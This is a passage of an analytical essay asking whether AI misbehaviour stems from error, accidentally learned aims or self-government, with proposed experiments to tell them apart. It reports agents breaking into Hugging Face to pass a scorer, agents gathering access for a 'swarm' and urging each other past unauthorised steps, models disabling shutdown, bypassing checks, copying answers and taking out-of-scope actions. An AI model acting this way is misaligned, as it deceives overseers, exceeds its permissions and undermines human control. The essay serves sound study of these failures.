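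Unintended behaviour is the result of error more often than it seems. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour for which investigators found a more innocent explanation. In one, models that were solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism for shutting them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The cause turned out to be confusion over whether the problems or the shutdown took priority, and the models stopped disabling the mechanism once the instructions made this clear.

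Error doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face so well. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but some of them had written, in the reasoning they produce before acting, that the attack was outside their task. METR (2025) had already found AI systems cheating in its own tests although they were aware that users would not want it. An accidental aim explains the attack better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed", and METR's investigation did not cover the question. If it did contribute, the agents would have acquired the aim of getting a passing score by accident, as the CoinRun agent acquired the aim of going right.

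Someone can knowingly break a rule without being self-governing. A kleptomaniac knows that the shop doesn't want her to take the scarf, but she can't help taking it. Similarly, if a system can't help trying to get a high score, its knowledge that people would object shows that it understands people but reveals little about whether it governs itself.

The best evidence for self-government in the Hugging Face case is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about what would help them pass and instead collected information and access for what they called the "collective" or the "swarm". That looks like a change of goal, and nobody at OpenAI wanted it. However, OpenAI also found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. Once, an agent paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised,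 and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. An agent that takes on whatever the group is doing has replaced one outside source of direction with another, and Kant would have called both heteronomy.

### How to tell them apart

The interpretations predict different behaviour, so experiments could help to distinguish them. Such experiments could test whether the system keeps the same aim across settings, endorses it on reflection, and corrects itself by its own standards.

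| Reading | In other settings | On reflection | After finding a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The behaviour stops once somebody clears up the confusion | The system disowns the behaviour | It returns to the designers' aim |
| Accidental aim | The behaviour continues wherever it serves the aim | The aim stays, whatever the arguments | It changes its methods and keeps the aim |
| Self-government | The behaviour continues as long as the system's reasons apply | The system keeps or drops the aim according to its reasons | It can change the aim itself |

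Researchers have studied stability the most. Langosco and colleagues varied the CoinRun levels to check whether their agent was going right or heading for the wall at the end, and the results suggested it was going right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model that had to add a small change to some software. An automatic check blocked the change because the software was full of old errors, and in 13 per cent of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing them. It did this less often when the investigators left fewer errors in the software, as one would expect if it was avoiding work. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, often cheated at puzzles and was very hard to persuade to stop, but it mostly stopped when it had a human opponent.

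Such tests are harder for the 2026 incidents. Anthropic, another AI company, used simulations to re-run cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. The models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about what the results show. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models in similar situations and test the effect of removing parts of the training data. Nobody seems to have published results of the training-data test for the Hugging Face agents.

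St ability can rule out a passing confusion, but it can't distinguish an accidental aim from a self-governed one. The CoinRun agent kept going right in level after level, though it had not chosen that aim. Instability is no better a guide. Other studies have found language models' preferences to be unsteady, but a self-governing agent might also drop an aim in a new setting because it had found a good reason to.

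Reflection is therefore the more important test, and nobody appears to have run it properly. Researchers could adapt the experiment proposed for the clip and staple machines by training two copies of a model to have opposite aims. They would show each copy a record of its behaviour, explain how training had produced that behaviour, and ask whether it wanted to keep its aim. If each copy endorsed its own aim and no argument changed its answer, the endorsement would be only another effect of the training.

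When the investigators studying Kimi K2 Thinking described the situation in the third person, the model never recommended leaving the errors unfixed. So it did not seem to approve of its own shortcut. But its advice and its behaviour might differ only because they draw on different parts of its training.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the model on which the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra builds, in simulated hacking exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, because the action seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute notes that knowing it was in a simulation may have influenced the model. These reasons might be the model's own standards for when a rule applies. Researchers could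 test this by setting up cases where the same reason counted against finishing the task. If the model considered harmlessness only when that allowed it to continue, it would be using harmlessness as an excuse.

Some systems have partly corrected themselves, but in each case people supplied the standard or the occasion. Wang and colleagues' models recovered because the researchers retrained them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the levels where the coin had moved. It turned back for coins without receiving more information about the reward, but it did so using an algorithm its makers had designed for that purpose. In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model had to write instructions that would make another model better at mathematics in general, but it often just copied in the answers to the practice problems. It stopped when the software around it made it write down,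 after every turn, whether it was in danger of doing so. This comes closest to self-correction because nobody told the model to stop, but somebody else had decided what it should check and when.

In a fuller test, researchers would leave out the question and give a system access to its own past work, with no reward for finding fault with it. They would then see whether the system noticed that it had broken a standard it applied to others, whether it changed its conduct, and whether the new conduct lasted when it made a task harder to finish. To count as fully self-governing, the system would also have to be able to correct its aim. If it only found a neater way to fool the scorer, it would have improved its methods but not its aim.

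A system could pass all these tests without doing anything its makers disliked. For example, an agent in the July test could have worked out how to join the attack, concluded that it had no right to break into Hugging Face's systems, and still refused after a hundred other agents urged it to join. If it could explain its refusal, and would have changed its mind for a good enough reason, it would have a better claim to govern itself than the agents that joined in, even though OpenAI would have wanted it to refuse.
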